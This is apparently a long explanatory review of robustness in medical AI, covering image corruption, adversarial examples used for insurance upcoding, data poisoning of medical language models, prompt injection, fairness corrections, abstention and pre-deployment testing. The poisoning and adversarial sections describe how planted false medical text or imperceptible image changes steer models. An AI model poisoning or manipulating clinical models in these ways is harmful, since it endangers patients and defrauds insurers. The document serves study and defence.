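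Mild faults did little harm. With the lightest blur, accuracy was still 90.3%. Except with contrast enhancement, accuracy fell steadily as two standard image-quality scores fell. Hospitals can't use these scores to reject bad images of live patients, however, because both scores compare a damaged image with its undamaged original, which a hospital doesn't have.

The most harmful fault varies with the task. *Per-Lesion Mask-Supervised Attention for Multi-Label Diabetic Retinopathy Lesion Detection* describes a model that finds signs of diabetic eye disease. Changes in brightness and contrast changed its average AUROC by at most 0.012, but sensor noise reduced it to 0.539 on one dataset, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. The developers had left noise out of the training images because it hides the smallest lesions.

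*Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification* (Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) measured the probability that a classifier still gives the right answer after a random change to the image. A network that recognised types of bowel tissue with 90.7% accuracy on clean images scored 40.2% under motion blur. A larger network that was more accurate on clean images scored 40.7% under blur. The paper does not compare its blur with what laboratory equipment produces, so these scores do not predict accuracy in practice.

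Corrupted images also make foundation models less accurate. *MedFM-Robust* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applied 40 kinds of corruption across eight types of medical imaging. When models answered questions about images, Gemini 2.5 Flash was the most accurate on clean images, at 67.0%, but lost 36.1 percentage points on corrupted ones. MedGemma, a model built for medicine, lost 3.1 points. In a separate task, outlining organs and lesions, nine of the 15 most damaging corruptions were specific to medical imaging, such as motion artefacts in eye scans, and a test designed for ordinary photographs would not have included them.

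The safe response to an unreadable image is to reject it. Cheng, Ong and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the robustness of vision-language models to medical image artefacts*, gave models images so distorted that nobody could reliably classify them. On average, the models flagged poor quality in 19.4% of the brain scans, 12.8% of the retinal scans and 11.5% of the chest X-rays. One version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged 62.9% of very noisy brain scans when it could answer freely, but 5.1% when the prompt required a structured answer. A product that accepts only "normal" or "diseased" may suppress a warning that the model could have given. Developers have since replaced several of the tested models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so these rates may be out of date.

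### Adversarial examples and medical billing

Finlayson and Kohane (2018) were among the first to study adversarial examples in medicine. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, they fooled image classifiers in three clinical fields, with and without access to the models' inner workings.

*Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* (Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues, 2019) describes a network that classified a photograph of a harmless mole as benign with more than 99% confidence. After a change to the photograph too small for people to see, the network classified the mole as malignant with 100% confidence. The chance of such a change arising by accident is close to zero, so the example shows that the network performs badly in the worst case, but not that it is unreliable with ordinary photographs.

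Researchers had already found adversarial examples for nearly every type of machine-learning model. Finlayson and colleagues then explained who in medicine would want to use them. US insurers decide whether to pay for care based on billing codes, and increasingly use machine learning to detect fraud. Some doctors and hospitals already bill for more expensive services than they provided, a practice called upcoding. Finlayson and colleagues cite an estimate that medical fraud is a $250 billion industry.

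Other behaviour is harder to judge. The Endocrine Society advised doctors treating patients with obesity to bill for the component conditions of metabolic syndrome rather than the syndrome itself, because insurers would probably refuse to pay for the latter. Such a claim is accurate, but the doctor has chosen the inputs to get a particular decision. An insurer might one day require a classifier to assess a photograph of a mole before it pays to have the mole removed. The clinic that supplies the photograph would then profit from a result that supported removal.

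Someone might also attack a model for reasons other than money. For example, a doctor might be certain that a patient needs an opioid that an insurer would refuse because of its risk model. Harming patients is a less plausible aim, and Axios' *A blind spot for medical AI* (2019) quotes Finlayson as saying, "There's way more effective ways to kill a person."

By this argument, an insurer's model looks more exposed than one a hospital runs on its own scans, because the insurer receives data from people with a stake in the result, while the hospital gains nothing by fooling its own model. Much of the data insurers receive is codes and text, but research has concentrated on images. Only one of the 274 records that Balendran and colleagues reviewed tested adversarial changes to clinical notes.

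### Poisoned training data

Language models learn from vast amounts of text, much of it from the web. NYU Langone reports that the neurosurgeon Eric Oermann and his team wanted to know whether this exposes medical models to deliberate misinformation. In the resulting study, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) simulated an attack by planting false medical information in a popular training dataset, according to AHRQ PSNet's summary for patient-safety specialists, *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025).

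*Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports that when the false text made up 0.001% of the training data, harmful answers to prompts meant to provoke them rose by 4.8%, while scores on standard language benchmarks did not change. It is unclear whether the 4.8% is a relative increase or a rise in percentage points, which makes the danger to patients hard to judge. The unchanged scores are a problem either way, because a benchmark averages over many questions and can easily miss errors confined to a few topics.

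Alber and colleagues proposed checking a model's answers against a biomedical knowledge graph, a database of established facts such as which drugs treat which diseases. The screen caught 91.9% of harmful answers and had an F1 score of 85.7%, where

F1 = 2 × sensitivity × positive predictive value / (sensitivity + positive predictive value).

Together, these figures imply that about 80% of the flagged answers were harmful. That share will be lower in everyday use if harmful answers are rarer there. The screen could flag a correct answer based on research too recent for the database, but it works the same way whether an error came from an attacker or from an honest mistake on a website.

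*Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (Abtahi, 2026) considers health systems as a whole. It uses 41 security studies to construct eight hypothetical scenarios, from radiology software to organ allocation. Its central claim is that 100 to 500 poisoned examples can compromise a model, however large the training set. If so, 250 poisoned images could compromise a model even among a million, and a hospital network cannot protect itself by collecting more data.

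Abtahi estimates that poisoning would commonly go unnoticed for 6 to 12 months, and for years in some settings. The resulting errors could look like drift or familiar health disparities. Privacy laws also make it harder for investigators to look for patterns by comparing records across patients and institutions.

The evidence behind the scenarios is limited. The study that Abtahi cites for a fixed number of examples tested language models, so applying it to X-ray classifiers is an extrapolation. Abtahi rates the support for five scenarios as "medium", based on studies in related fields, and for the other three as "low". None has "high" support, which would require directly relevant studies in health care.

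In prompt injection, text inside a document acts as an instruction to the language model reading it. According to *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II*, this is often a more pressing risk than poisoning for tools already in use.

### What defences cost

*Key Technology Considerations in Developing and Deploying Machine Learning Models* lists three kinds of defence against adversarial examples: making the data harder to manipulate, making the model more resistant, and adding other models that detect suspicious inputs. A common way to make a model more resistant is adversarial training, which replaces the usual average loss with

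(1/n) × Σ max L(f(xᵢ + δ), yᵢ), where each maximum is over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ γ.

Training then favours features that a small change cannot alter, which can reduce accuracy on ordinary images. Suppose a model can classify 85% of mole photographs correctly from the outline alone, and 95% if it also uses faint textures. If a tiny change to the image can reverse the textures, a model that resists such changes has to ignore the textures, and its accuracy stays at 85%. Finlayson and colleagues wrote in 2019 that general-purpose defences materially reduced accuracy, and that nobody had yet built models that were both highly accurate and robust to adversarial examples. They gave no figure for the loss of accuracy in medical models.

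Whether such a loss is worthwhile depends on how common attacks are. In the mole example, suppose the undefended model gets every attacked image wrong and the defended one is right 85% of the time regardless. If attackers alter a share a of the images, the undefended model's accuracy is 0.95 × (1 − a), which drops below 0.85 only when a exceeds about 10.5%. If the defence cost two percentage points instead of ten, the break-even share would be about 2.1%. A hospital analysing its own scans is probably far below both figures, but an insurer might not be, at least for procedures where fraud pays well. (The calculation treats all errors as equally serious. One successful attack on an organ-allocation model could do more harm than many ordinary mistakes.)

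Some defences do not change the model. Finlayson and colleagues suggest storing a digital fingerprint of each image at the moment of capture, so that investigators can check whether the model received the same file. This does not reduce diagnostic accuracy, but it requires secure storage and cannot detect anything done before capture, such as choosing a favourable camera angle. Abtahi proposes running several different models side by side and having staff investigate when they disagree. Abtahi says this scheme has not been validated, and that its computing requirements and the number of false alarms are still unknown.

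Researchers disagree about how urgent the threat of deliberate attacks is. *Extending ZACH-ViT to Robust Medical Imaging* (2026) argues that compression, blur, noise and differences between scanners are more likely to cause failures than carefully optimised attacks. Abtahi writes that poisoning is certain to occur in clinical AI and that only the timing is in question. Neither Abtahi nor Finlayson and colleagues document a widespread attack on clinical models. Because poisoning could stay hidden for a long time, the lack of reports is only weak reassurance, though it is not evidence that poisoning is under way. For a hospital choosing an image classifier, ordinary corruption is the better-supported concern, since blur and compression occur without an attacker.

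Finlayson and colleagues opposed keeping vulnerable models out of use until they are fully resistant, because the delay might harm more patients than the attacks would. They also warned that early rules could target the wrong threats. They still favoured modest steps now, such as the fingerprint, partly because hospital computer systems are hard to update and a defence begun only after the first serious attack could take a long time to put in place.

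## Training methods meant to make models robust

Adversarial training makes a model resist small deliberate changes to its input. Other training methods aim at robustness to a new hospital, or at similar performance for every subgroup. All of them modify ordinary training, which minimises the average loss over the n training cases:

(1/n) × Σ L(f(xᵢ), yᵢ).

Machine-learning researchers call this empirical risk minimisation. If the patients fall into groups, the same average can be written as

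Σ (n_g / n) × L_g,

where n_g is the number of patients in group g and L_g is their average loss. A group that makes up 2% of the data gets 2% of the weight, so training can accept a large loss there in return for a small improvement elsewhere.

### What each method changes

Developers can keep this formula and collect data from more hospitals. The model then learns from more kinds of patients and scanners, and a feature that predicts disease at only one hospital becomes less useful. But this works best if the hospitals have similar rates of disease. Otherwise the model uses the hospital itself as a shortcut for predicting disease, as in the pneumonia study by Zech and colleagues.

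Data augmentation adds altered copies of the training images and keeps their labels, so that the model learns to ignore the alterations. Wang, Kuo and colleagues (2024), in *Drop the shortcuts*, rotated, slanted, shrank and warped chest X-rays to make the patients' demographics harder to detect. Differences in error rate fell by about 5% between racial groups, 14% between age groups and 22% between the sexes. The method does not require data on patients' race, age or sex. But it assumes that the alterations leave the signs of disease intact, and shrinking an X-ray to 40% of its size, the most extreme setting, could hide small signs.

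Reweighting counts patients from small groups more heavily in the training loss, and resampling has a similar effect by using their images more often. If all G groups get equal weight, the objective becomes (1/G) × Σ L_g, where L_g is the average loss for group g. To use either method, developers have to know each patient's group. They also can't make up for missing information this way, since using the same 50 images twenty times doesn't add new patients.

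Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) considers only the group with the highest loss. It looks for the model f that minimises

max L_g, over all groups g.

During training, the algorithm shifts weight towards whichever group currently has the highest loss. This protects only the groups that developers have defined in advance. It can also waste weight on a group whose loss is high because its images are blurred or its labels are wrong, which no model could fix.

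Adversarial removal tries to delete information about the hospital or the patient's demographic group. As in the shortcut test by Brown and colleagues, developers attach a second network that predicts the group from the first network's internal values. They train the first network to minimise

(disease loss) − λ × (second network's loss),

which favours internal values that predict the disease well and the group badly. (No attacker is involved, despite the name.) The best-known version is DANN. A variant called CDANN removes the information separately among patients with the disease and patients without it. Both versions assume that the diagnosis doesn't depend on the information they remove.

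### Three objectives that choose three models

Suppose a hospital has 900 younger and 100 older patients, and developers can choose between three models. For simplicity, the loss is the error rate.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors, 900 younger patients | 45 (5%) | 72 (8%) | 117 (13%) |
| Errors, 100 older patients | 30 (30%) | 16 (16%) | 13 (13%) |
| Average over all patients | **7.5%** | 8.8% | 13% |
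| Average with equal weight per group | 17.5% | **12%** | 13% |
| Worst group | 30% | 16% | **13%** |

Ordinary training selects model A, equal weighting selects B, and group DRO selects C. Moving from A to B prevents 14 errors among older patients and causes 27 among younger ones. Some hospitals might accept that, especially if errors are more dangerous for older patients. Moving from B to C prevents three more errors among older patients and causes 45 more among younger ones.

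Model C has no gap between the groups, mostly because it performs poorly on younger patients. Researchers call this levelling down. *FairLLaVA* (2026) similarly reports that several models that write chest X-ray reports had small gaps between demographic groups but performed much worse overall than the best models.

### 3,456 chest X-ray models

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, tested whether these corrections still work when a model is used at another hospital. They trained 3,456 networks on MIMIC-CXR, a set of 357,167 chest X-rays from Boston, one for each combination of four prediction tasks, four ways of grouping patients, six training methods, 12 settings and three random starting points. The tasks were to detect an enlarged heart, pleural effusion, pneumothorax, or an X-ray with no finding. Patients were grouped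 by age, sex, race, and sex and race combined. The training methods were ordinary training, resampling, group DRO, DANN, CDANN and a general technique that averages a network's weights during training.

The researchers measured unfairness as the difference between two groups in how often the model missed disease. With ordinary training, this gap reached 30 percentage points between age groups. For an enlarged heart, it was 20 points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 to 100. Group DRO and DANN could close that gap on new images from the same Boston dataset while keeping a similar AUROC. Corrections also reduced gaps on skin and eye images with little loss in overall performance.

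Other measures got worse in some cases. Among the networks for "no finding", those with smaller gaps between groups in missed disease tended to have larger gaps in calibration. The correlation was −0.85 for age and −0.45 for sex and race combined. Fairer networks also had lower F1 scores.

Yang and colleagues then tested the networks on five other chest X-ray datasets, from the United States, Spain and Vietnam. Networks with a higher AUROC in Boston tended to have a higher one elsewhere. Fairness in Boston predicted fairness elsewhere less reliably. The researchers calculated the correlation between the fairness gap in Boston and the gap elsewhere for each of the 16 combinations of task and grouping.

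| Correlation between the gaps in Boston and elsewhere | Combinations |
|---|---|
| 0.5 or higher | 8 |
| Positive but below 0.5 | 3 |
| Negative | 5 |

The correlation between networks' fairness gaps in Boston and their gaps elsewhere was 0.98 for effusion and age, so choosing the fairest network in Boston would have worked well elsewhere. For pneumothorax and the combined grouping by sex and race, the correlation was −0.50, so networks with smaller gaps in Boston tended to have larger gaps elsewhere.

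A gap in error rates can appear because a shift harms one group more than another. In a separate test, Yang and colleagues took a network trained at Stanford to recognise X-rays with no finding and applied it in Boston. At Stanford, it missed disease in women and men about equally often. In Boston, this error rate rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 points for men, opening a gap of 3.2 points. Correcting the network at Stanford could not have prevented this, because it had almost no gap there.

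A developer usually has to choose a model before seeing data from the hospitals that will use it. Yang and colleagues compared eight rules for making this choice from the original data alone. They considered only networks whose AUROC was close to that of the best ordinarily trained one. For each rule, they measured how far the chosen network's gap between demographic groups at outside hospitals exceeded the smallest gap achievable there. Choosing the network whose internal values were least useful for predicting a patient's demographic group led, on average, to smaller gaps at outside hospitals than choosing the network with the smallest gap on the original data. Of the training methods, DANN did best.

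The published p-values for these comparisons, as low as 10⁻¹¹⁷, exaggerate the certainty. They appear to come from treating 1,000 bootstrap resamples as separate observations, although the comparison covers only 42 combinations of dataset, task and grouping, many of which share the same images. Only one of the outside datasets recorded race. The tests at other hospitals used only chest X-rays, so they do not show whether fairness carries over for skin and eye images.

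### How much demographic information to remove

Later work supports reducing demographic information in some cases but argues against removing all of it. Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, start from the fact that many diseases are more common in some groups than in others. If a model's internal values contain no information about the group, the model must flag the same share of patients in every group. Let π₀ and π₁ be the prevalence of the disease in two groups, and e₀ and e₁ the model's error rates. Then

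e₀ + e₁ ≥ |π₀ − π₁|.

For example, suppose that 30% of older patients and 10% of younger patients have a disease. A model that flags 10% of each group could be right about every younger patient, but it would miss at least 20 of every 100 older ones. If it flagged 30% of each group, it would raise at least 20 false alarms per 100 younger patients. Removing all information about age therefore causes errors that the model might otherwise have avoided.

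Removing the information separately among sick and healthy patients, as CDANN does, avoids this problem, because the model can still flag more patients in the group with more disease. In theory, it also gives both groups the same sensitivity and specificity, which stay equal even if prevalence changes. Its main drawbacks are that it worsens calibration by group and may remove real differences in how a disease appears.

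Parikh and colleagues tested both approaches on chest X-rays from Stanford. They removed half of the women with the disease from the data to widen the difference in prevalence between the sexes. The table shows the results for pulmonary oedema (fluid in the lungs).

| | Ordinary training | Sex information removed overall | Sex information removed among sick and healthy separately |
|---|---|---|---|
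| AUROC for oedema | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| AUROC for predicting sex from internal values | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| Gap in error rates | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Difference in calibration intercept | 0.09 | 0.80 | 0.58 |

Both methods reduced the gap in error rates and barely changed the AUROC, but they worsened calibration. A difference of 0.80 in the intercept means that, at the same predicted risk, the odds of disease are roughly 2.2 times as high in one sex as in the other. This agrees with the trade-off Yang and colleagues found.

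The gap in error rates shrank even with the overall method, although in theory that method can widen it. Neither method removed all the information about sex, and Parikh and colleagues suggest that incomplete removal may also explain the benefits found in earlier studies. On one non-medical dataset, where the overall method removed nearly all the group information, the gap rose from 0.05 to 0.31. Parikh and colleagues recommend keeping only as much demographic information as accurate prediction requires.

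Some gaps between patient groups may be fixable without retraining. Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026), in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, tested 117 chest X-ray models, each with one decision threshold for all patients. Within each of two hospitals, no model's AUROC differed significantly between racial groups, but the false positive rate did in 107 models at one hospital and 54 at the other. Across all models, the median difference was 12 false alarms per 100 X-rays without the finding at the first hospital and 6 at the second.

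This pattern can arise when a model ranks patients equally well within each group but gives one group higher scores overall. Raising the threshold for that group would reduce its false alarms without retraining, but the model would then miss more disease in that group. The hospital would also have to use a patient's race in the decision. Lotfinia and colleagues did not test this remedy. Their tests could also have missed moderate differences in ranking. At the first hospital, a typical AUROC gap had to exceed about 0.08 to count as significant, even before the correction for testing many models.

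For age, however, AUROC differed significantly between groups within hospitals in 64 of the 117 models, so a new threshold could not fully correct those models. Yang and colleagues used the same threshold for all groups, which may have caused some of the gaps they measured by race or sex.

*On the Interplay of Human-AI Alignment, Fairness, and Performance Trade-offs in Medical Imaging* (2025) found that aligning models with human judgement reduced gaps between age groups and between the sexes in 27 of 30 comparisons on outside datasets. The comparisons are not fully independent, because they apply five related measures to the same three datasets.

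### Fine-tuning pathology foundation models

Retraining a foundation model from scratch is expensive, so researchers have tried to correct existing models with a short period of further training, called fine-tuning. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* fine-tuned ten models, and all ten improved on the version of the Robustness Index that runs from 0 to 1. The researchers also tested the models on three sets of practical tasks.

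| Measure | Average before | Average after | Models that improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness Index | 0.72 | 0.87 | 10 of 10 |
| Predicting gene activity (correlation) | 0.398 | 0.411 | 9 of 10 |
| Analysing small image patches (sum of ranks, lower is better) | 62 | 49 | 8 of 10 |
| Analysing whole slides (average score, %) | 54.9 | 56.6 | 10 of 10 |

The paper's conclusion that there was "no observed trade-off" is true of the averages but not of every model. Four of the ten models scored 0.3 to 1.1 points lower than before when a simple classifier used their embeddings to recognise tissue. Some models also remained fragile. On the Camelyon tumour patches, Phikon's index rose from 0.011 to 0.244, which is still below 0.5, so the medical centre continued to influence its embeddings more than the tissue did.

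The paper does not disclose the fine-tuning recipe, so other researchers cannot check it or apply it to their own models. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) describes a similar method, SPECTRA, in full. SPECTRA uses a public dataset in which researchers stained thin, neighbouring slices of the same tissue in 13 ways and scanned each on seven machines, giving 91 versions of every patch.

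At each step, SPECTRA takes 900 patches in one version and the same 900 locations in another. For each patch i, it lowers the loss (slightly simplified here)

−log [ exp(s_ii / τ) / Σ exp(s_ij / τ) ], with the sum over all 900 candidates j.

Here s_ij is the similarity between the embedding of patch i in the first version and that of patch j in the second, and τ is a constant set to 0.07. The loss is low when a patch is more similar to its own counterpart than to the other 899 candidates. All the candidates share the same stain and scanner, so the model can identify the right one only by its tissue. SPECTRA trains a set of added weights less than 5% of the model's size and needs no diagnoses.

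The Robustness Index of all seven models tested was 0.05 to 0.37 higher afterwards. These gains are somewhat overstated because the developers also used the index to decide when to stop training. On 38 slide-classification tasks not used for that decision, the average AUROC rose for every model, by 0.01 to 0.04.

However, average calibration got worse for four of the seven models. Accuracy also fell on one set of cancer images from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a large public collection, in 20 of 21 comparisons and by an average of five points. Each tissue-source code in that collection belongs to a single type of cancer, so a model can use traces of the source as a shortcut. The drop may mean that fine-tuning removed this shortcut, which would be good, or that it removed useful information about the tissue, but the experiments don't show which. Neither paper tested whether pathologists or patients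 at a new hospital would get more accurate diagnoses.

### Abstention and unfamiliar inputs

No training method covers every patient or scanner that a model will meet, so developers can add a safeguard that operates when the model is in use. With abstention, the system gives no answer in doubtful cases and passes them to a doctor. A simple rule is to answer only if

max(p, 1 − p) ≥ c,

where p is the predicted risk and c is a chosen level of confidence, such as 0.9. Raising c usually lowers the error rate among the remaining answers, but it also sends more cases to the doctor. The rule works only if the model is less confident when it is wrong. A model that has learned a shortcut may be very confident, because the hospital's marker is perfectly clear in the image.

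Out-of-distribution detection checks whether an input resembles the training data, whatever the model predicts. One common method computes

D(z) = (z − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (z − μ),

where z is the embedding of the new image, μ is the average embedding in the training data, and S is the covariance matrix, which describes how the embeddings vary. The system rejects the image if D(z) is above a limit that, for example, only 5% of familiar images exceed. This can catch a knee X-ray sent to a chest X-ray model, and it may catch images from an unusual scanner.

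Both safeguards can fail for a subgroup even when they appear to work well overall. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have a rare form of a disease that the model often misses with high confidence.

| | Common cases | Rare form | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Errors without abstention | 90 (10%) | 20 (20%) | 110 (11%) |
| Patients who still get an answer | 720 | 90 | 810 |
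| Errors among those answers | 20 (2.8%) | 18 (20%) | 38 (4.7%) |

Abstention cuts the overall error rate by more than half but does not lower it for patients with the rare form. The ratio of their error rate to that of the other patients therefore rises from two to about seven.

An out-of-distribution detector might not help these patients either, because their images can look ordinary. The model tested in Dresden missed most clots in the smallest lung arteries, and a detector might miss them too. A clot that small changes very little of a CT scan, so the whole image may still resemble the training data.

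Even when a detector rejects images from a subgroup more often, the hospital may not notice. If the detector rejects 5% of most patients' images but 15% of those from a subgroup that makes up 2% of patients, the overall rejection rate rises only from 5% to 5.2%. Staff would have to count rejections separately for that subgroup, which requires knowing that it exists.

Robust training can also make it harder to detect images from unfamiliar scanners. If fine-tuning removes information about the scanner from the embeddings, a detector that uses those embeddings may not flag images from a new one. This is harmless if the new scanner doesn't affect the diagnosis. In case it does, developers can run the detector on a separate network, or check the scanner's name in the image file against a list of machines they have tested the model on.

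## Finding failures before deployment

However developers train a model, they need to find out where it fails before patients depend on it. They usually rely on its score on held-out patients, but a high score can hide serious failures.

### Equal scores, different models

Training usually starts from random weights, so running the same program twice on the same data produces two different models, often with almost the same test score. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified if it can return many models that do about equally well on held-out data from the same source. This matters if those models behave differently on other data.

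The cause is easiest to see in logistic regression. Suppose that a diseased retina has two visible signs, each coded +1 if present and −1 if absent, and that every available image shows either both signs or neither. The training rule given earlier changes each weight according to its feature's values. Since the two features have identical values, both weights change by the same amount and the difference between them stays the same. One run might start with weights of 0.5 and −0.5 and finish at 1.5 and 0.5. Another might start at −0.5 and 0.5 and finish at 0.5 and 1.5.

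Both models give log odds of +2 to every patient with the signs and −2 to every patient without them, so testing on these images cannot distinguish the models. Then a clinic buys a camera that cannot detect the second sign, which leaves that feature at 0. For a patient with the first sign, one model predicts a risk of 82% and the other predicts 62%.

D'Amour and colleagues found similar behaviour in a network that detects diabetic retinopathy. They trained ten versions that differed only in their random weights at the start of the final stage of training. They tested each version on 3,712 ordinary test images and on 287 images from a type of camera that was absent from the training data. The ten AUROCs varied more on the new camera type, and the smaller number of images did not explain the difference (p = 0.007). Two versions had almost identical calibration on each of the four camera types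 in the training data but clearly different calibration on the new one.

The evidence from a second network, which classifies skin conditions, is weaker. Across ten versions of the network, accuracy seemed to vary more within some skin types than overall. D'Amour and colleagues shuffled the skin-type labels to see how much variation chance alone would produce. Accuracy varied more than chance would easily explain for only one of the four skin types they tested, type IV on a six-point scale from lightest to darkest (p = 0.03). With four tests, at least one p-value that low would occur by chance about one time in nine, and the researchers call the result exploratory.

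Underspecification differs from the hospital shortcuts described earlier, which every version of a network will tend to learn if the hospital's marker predicts disease in the training data. When training is underspecified, chance determines which features each version uses, so one version may fail where another works. A test of one version is therefore weak evidence about the next, even if only the random starting point has changed. Developers can train several versions and keep the one that does best on images from unfamiliar cameras, which need not reduce accuracy on ordinary images. They then need fresh images for the final score, because the chosen version may have done best partly by luck.

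### Weak subgroups inside a good average

One label often covers several kinds of case. The label "lung cancer", for example, includes solid and partly solid tumours, near the centre of the lung or near its edge. If nobody has labelled the kinds separately, a model can do badly on one of them without anyone noticing. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) call this hidden stratification in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*.

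Their main example is a network that detects collapsed lungs in a public set of chest X-rays. A radiologist reviewed its mistakes and noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it missed had no chest drain, the treatment tube mentioned earlier as a possible shortcut. She then labelled the test images by whether they showed a drain.

| Test images | AUROC | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.87 | not given |
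| With a chest drain | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Without a chest drain | 0.77 | 0.60 |

Chest drains appeared in 80% of the test images with a collapsed lung, so the overall score mostly reflected patients doctors had already diagnosed and treated. The network was much worse at finding collapsed lungs in untreated patients.

Besides spurious features like the drain, a model can do worse on a subgroup because its cases are hard to see, uncommon or poorly labelled. A network for hip fractures found 98.1% of all fractures, but 90.0% of the subtle ones and 91.1% of those in the neck of the thigh bone, which were less common in the data. In a set of bone X-rays labelled "normal" or "abnormal", 40% of cases of degenerative joint disease were wrongly labelled "normal". A model's AUROC was 0.76 for degenerative joint disease, compared with 0.91 overall.

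Simple arithmetic explains why an average can conceal so much. Suppose that a model detects 95% of sick patients in general but only 50% in a subgroup that makes up 5% of them. Its overall sensitivity is

0.95 × 95% + 0.05 × 50% = 92.75%,

or about 93%. With 300 sick patients in the test set, chance alone could easily produce a drop of two points, so a developer who had expected 95% would have little reason to investigate.

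Measuring the subgroup separately takes a lot of patients. To estimate a sensitivity p to within d either way, with 95% confidence, a study needs roughly

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

sick patients. For a sensitivity near 90% and a margin of 5 percentage points, n is about 138. If 2% of people have the disease and 5% belong to the subgroup, only one person in 1,000 is both sick and in the subgroup. The study would have to test about 138,000 people.

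Developers can avoid some of this work by searching several hospitals' archives for 138 confirmed cases from the subgroup, since only sick patients count towards sensitivity. Detecting a gross failure also takes far fewer patients than measuring sensitivity precisely. With only ten sick patients from the subgroup, a model with 95% sensitivity would miss three or more about 1% of the time, while a model with 50% sensitivity would do so about 95% of the time. But if a developer tested 50 subgroups this way and flagged any with three or more misses, there would be a 44% chance of at least one false alarm even if the model had 95% sensitivity in every subgroup, so any weakness found needs to be confirmed on new patients.

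### Leakage

A test score can also be too high because of leakage, which gives the model information during training or testing that it would not have about a new patient.

Leakage often occurs when the same patient is in both the training and test data. The chest X-ray set in the drain study has 112,120 images from 30,805 patients, or between three and four each on average. Suppose a developer randomly assigns 80% of the images to training. If a patient has four images and one lands in the test set, there is a 99% chance (1 − 0.2³) that at least one of the other three is in the training set. The network may then recognise the patient's ribs or pacemaker and repeat the label it learned. In *Validation and algorithmic audit of a deep learning system*, Oakden-Rayner, Gale and colleagues (2022) avoided this problem by keeping all of a patient's images on one side of the split. That works only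 if the records identify the patient, which many of the merged COVID-19 datasets did not do reliably.

Information from later in a patient's care can leak too. D'Amour and colleagues discuss the surgical ink that doctors draw around suspicious moles. The doctor may have judged a mole suspicious using facts that are not in the photograph, such as how fast it had grown, so a model that uses the ink will score higher on the test set than one that uses only the skin. In practice, the ink will not be there yet, because the model is supposed to help the doctor make that judgement.

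In hospital records, a drug order or diagnosis code may leak the outcome a model is meant to predict. If a sepsis model receives every antibiotic given during a stay, it can identify the patients whose doctors already suspected sepsis. To prevent this, developers have to set the time at which the model will make its prediction and exclude everything entered later from its inputs.

### Stress tests from a written specification

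A stress test checks one behaviour on inputs chosen for the purpose. Testers can split the test set by a feature such as skin type, collect new images that differ in a known way, or alter a single image and see whether the prediction changes, as in shortcut tests that swap the markers on two X-rays.

Xian and colleagues propose that developers first write down which variations the model should tolerate, then turn each into a test. They wrote two sample specifications, one for a chatbot that helps people buy non-prescription medicines and one for a tool that drafts reports on MRI scans. The first two columns of the table below follow the MRI specification. The tests and pass marks are hypothetical.

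| Expected variation | Allowed response | Possible test and pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Scanners from the four largest manufacturers | A correct report | 200 scans from each; error rates within 3 points of one another |
| Common imaging artefacts | A correct report, or a refusal if quality is too low | The same scans with motion blur added; no confident wrong findings |
| Images that do not resemble human anatomy | A refusal | 100 such images; at least 99 refusals |
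| Typing errors and rewording in the request | The same report | Ten wordings of each request; the same findings every time |

Few developers test robustness thoroughly. Xian and colleagues examined more than 50 biomedical foundation models and found no robustness assessment for 31.4%. For another 33.3%, the evidence included similar performance on several datasets, which is hard to interpret because nobody knows exactly how the datasets differ. Only 9.8% were tested on data from external sites, and 5.9% on deliberately shifted data.

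The specification should also cover missing data. Bakumenko and colleagues give the example of a model that combines doctors' notes with vital signs. If the notes are unavailable, the model should fall back on the vital signs in a predictable way. A tester can check this by deleting the notes.

The choice of measure matters as much as the choice of variation. When Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tested their hip-fracture network from Adelaide on X-rays from Stanford, its AUROC fell only from 0.994 to 0.980. But at the threshold chosen in Adelaide, its sensitivity fell from 95.5% to 75.0%, which the researchers say would make it unusable there. The network would still have passed a specification that listed only AUROC. Lowering the threshold from 0.62 to 0.0001 raised sensitivity to about 97%, with a specificity of 88%. These figures come from only 40 fractures and 41 healthy hips, and the researchers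 picked the new threshold on the same images, so its performance on new patients could be worse.

A stress test needs a specification, suitable inputs and correct labels, and it gives a pass or fail for each listed variation. It misses unlisted variations and can also miss combinations of listed ones. For example, a model may work on blurred images and on images from an unfamiliar scanner, but fail on blurred images from that scanner. Ten variations make 45 pairs, and few teams will test them all.

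### ModelAuditor

*An autonomous agent for auditing and improving the reliability of clinical AI* (Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) describes ModelAuditor, which automates part of this work for image classifiers. The version in the paper runs on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model that has since been superseded. The user specifies where the classifier will operate, and two copies of the language model then debate which performance measures and image changes to use. ModelAuditor runs the tests, writes a report and suggests how to retrain the classifier. An audit takes five to ten minutes on a laptop and costs less than 50 US cents.

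The catalogue's 22 simulated changes cover lighting and colour (brightness, contrast, hue, saturation), image quality (noise, blur, motion blur, compression, pixelation), geometry (rotation, flips, zoom, changes of perspective) and a few others, such as erasing part of the image. None changes the mix of patients or diseases.

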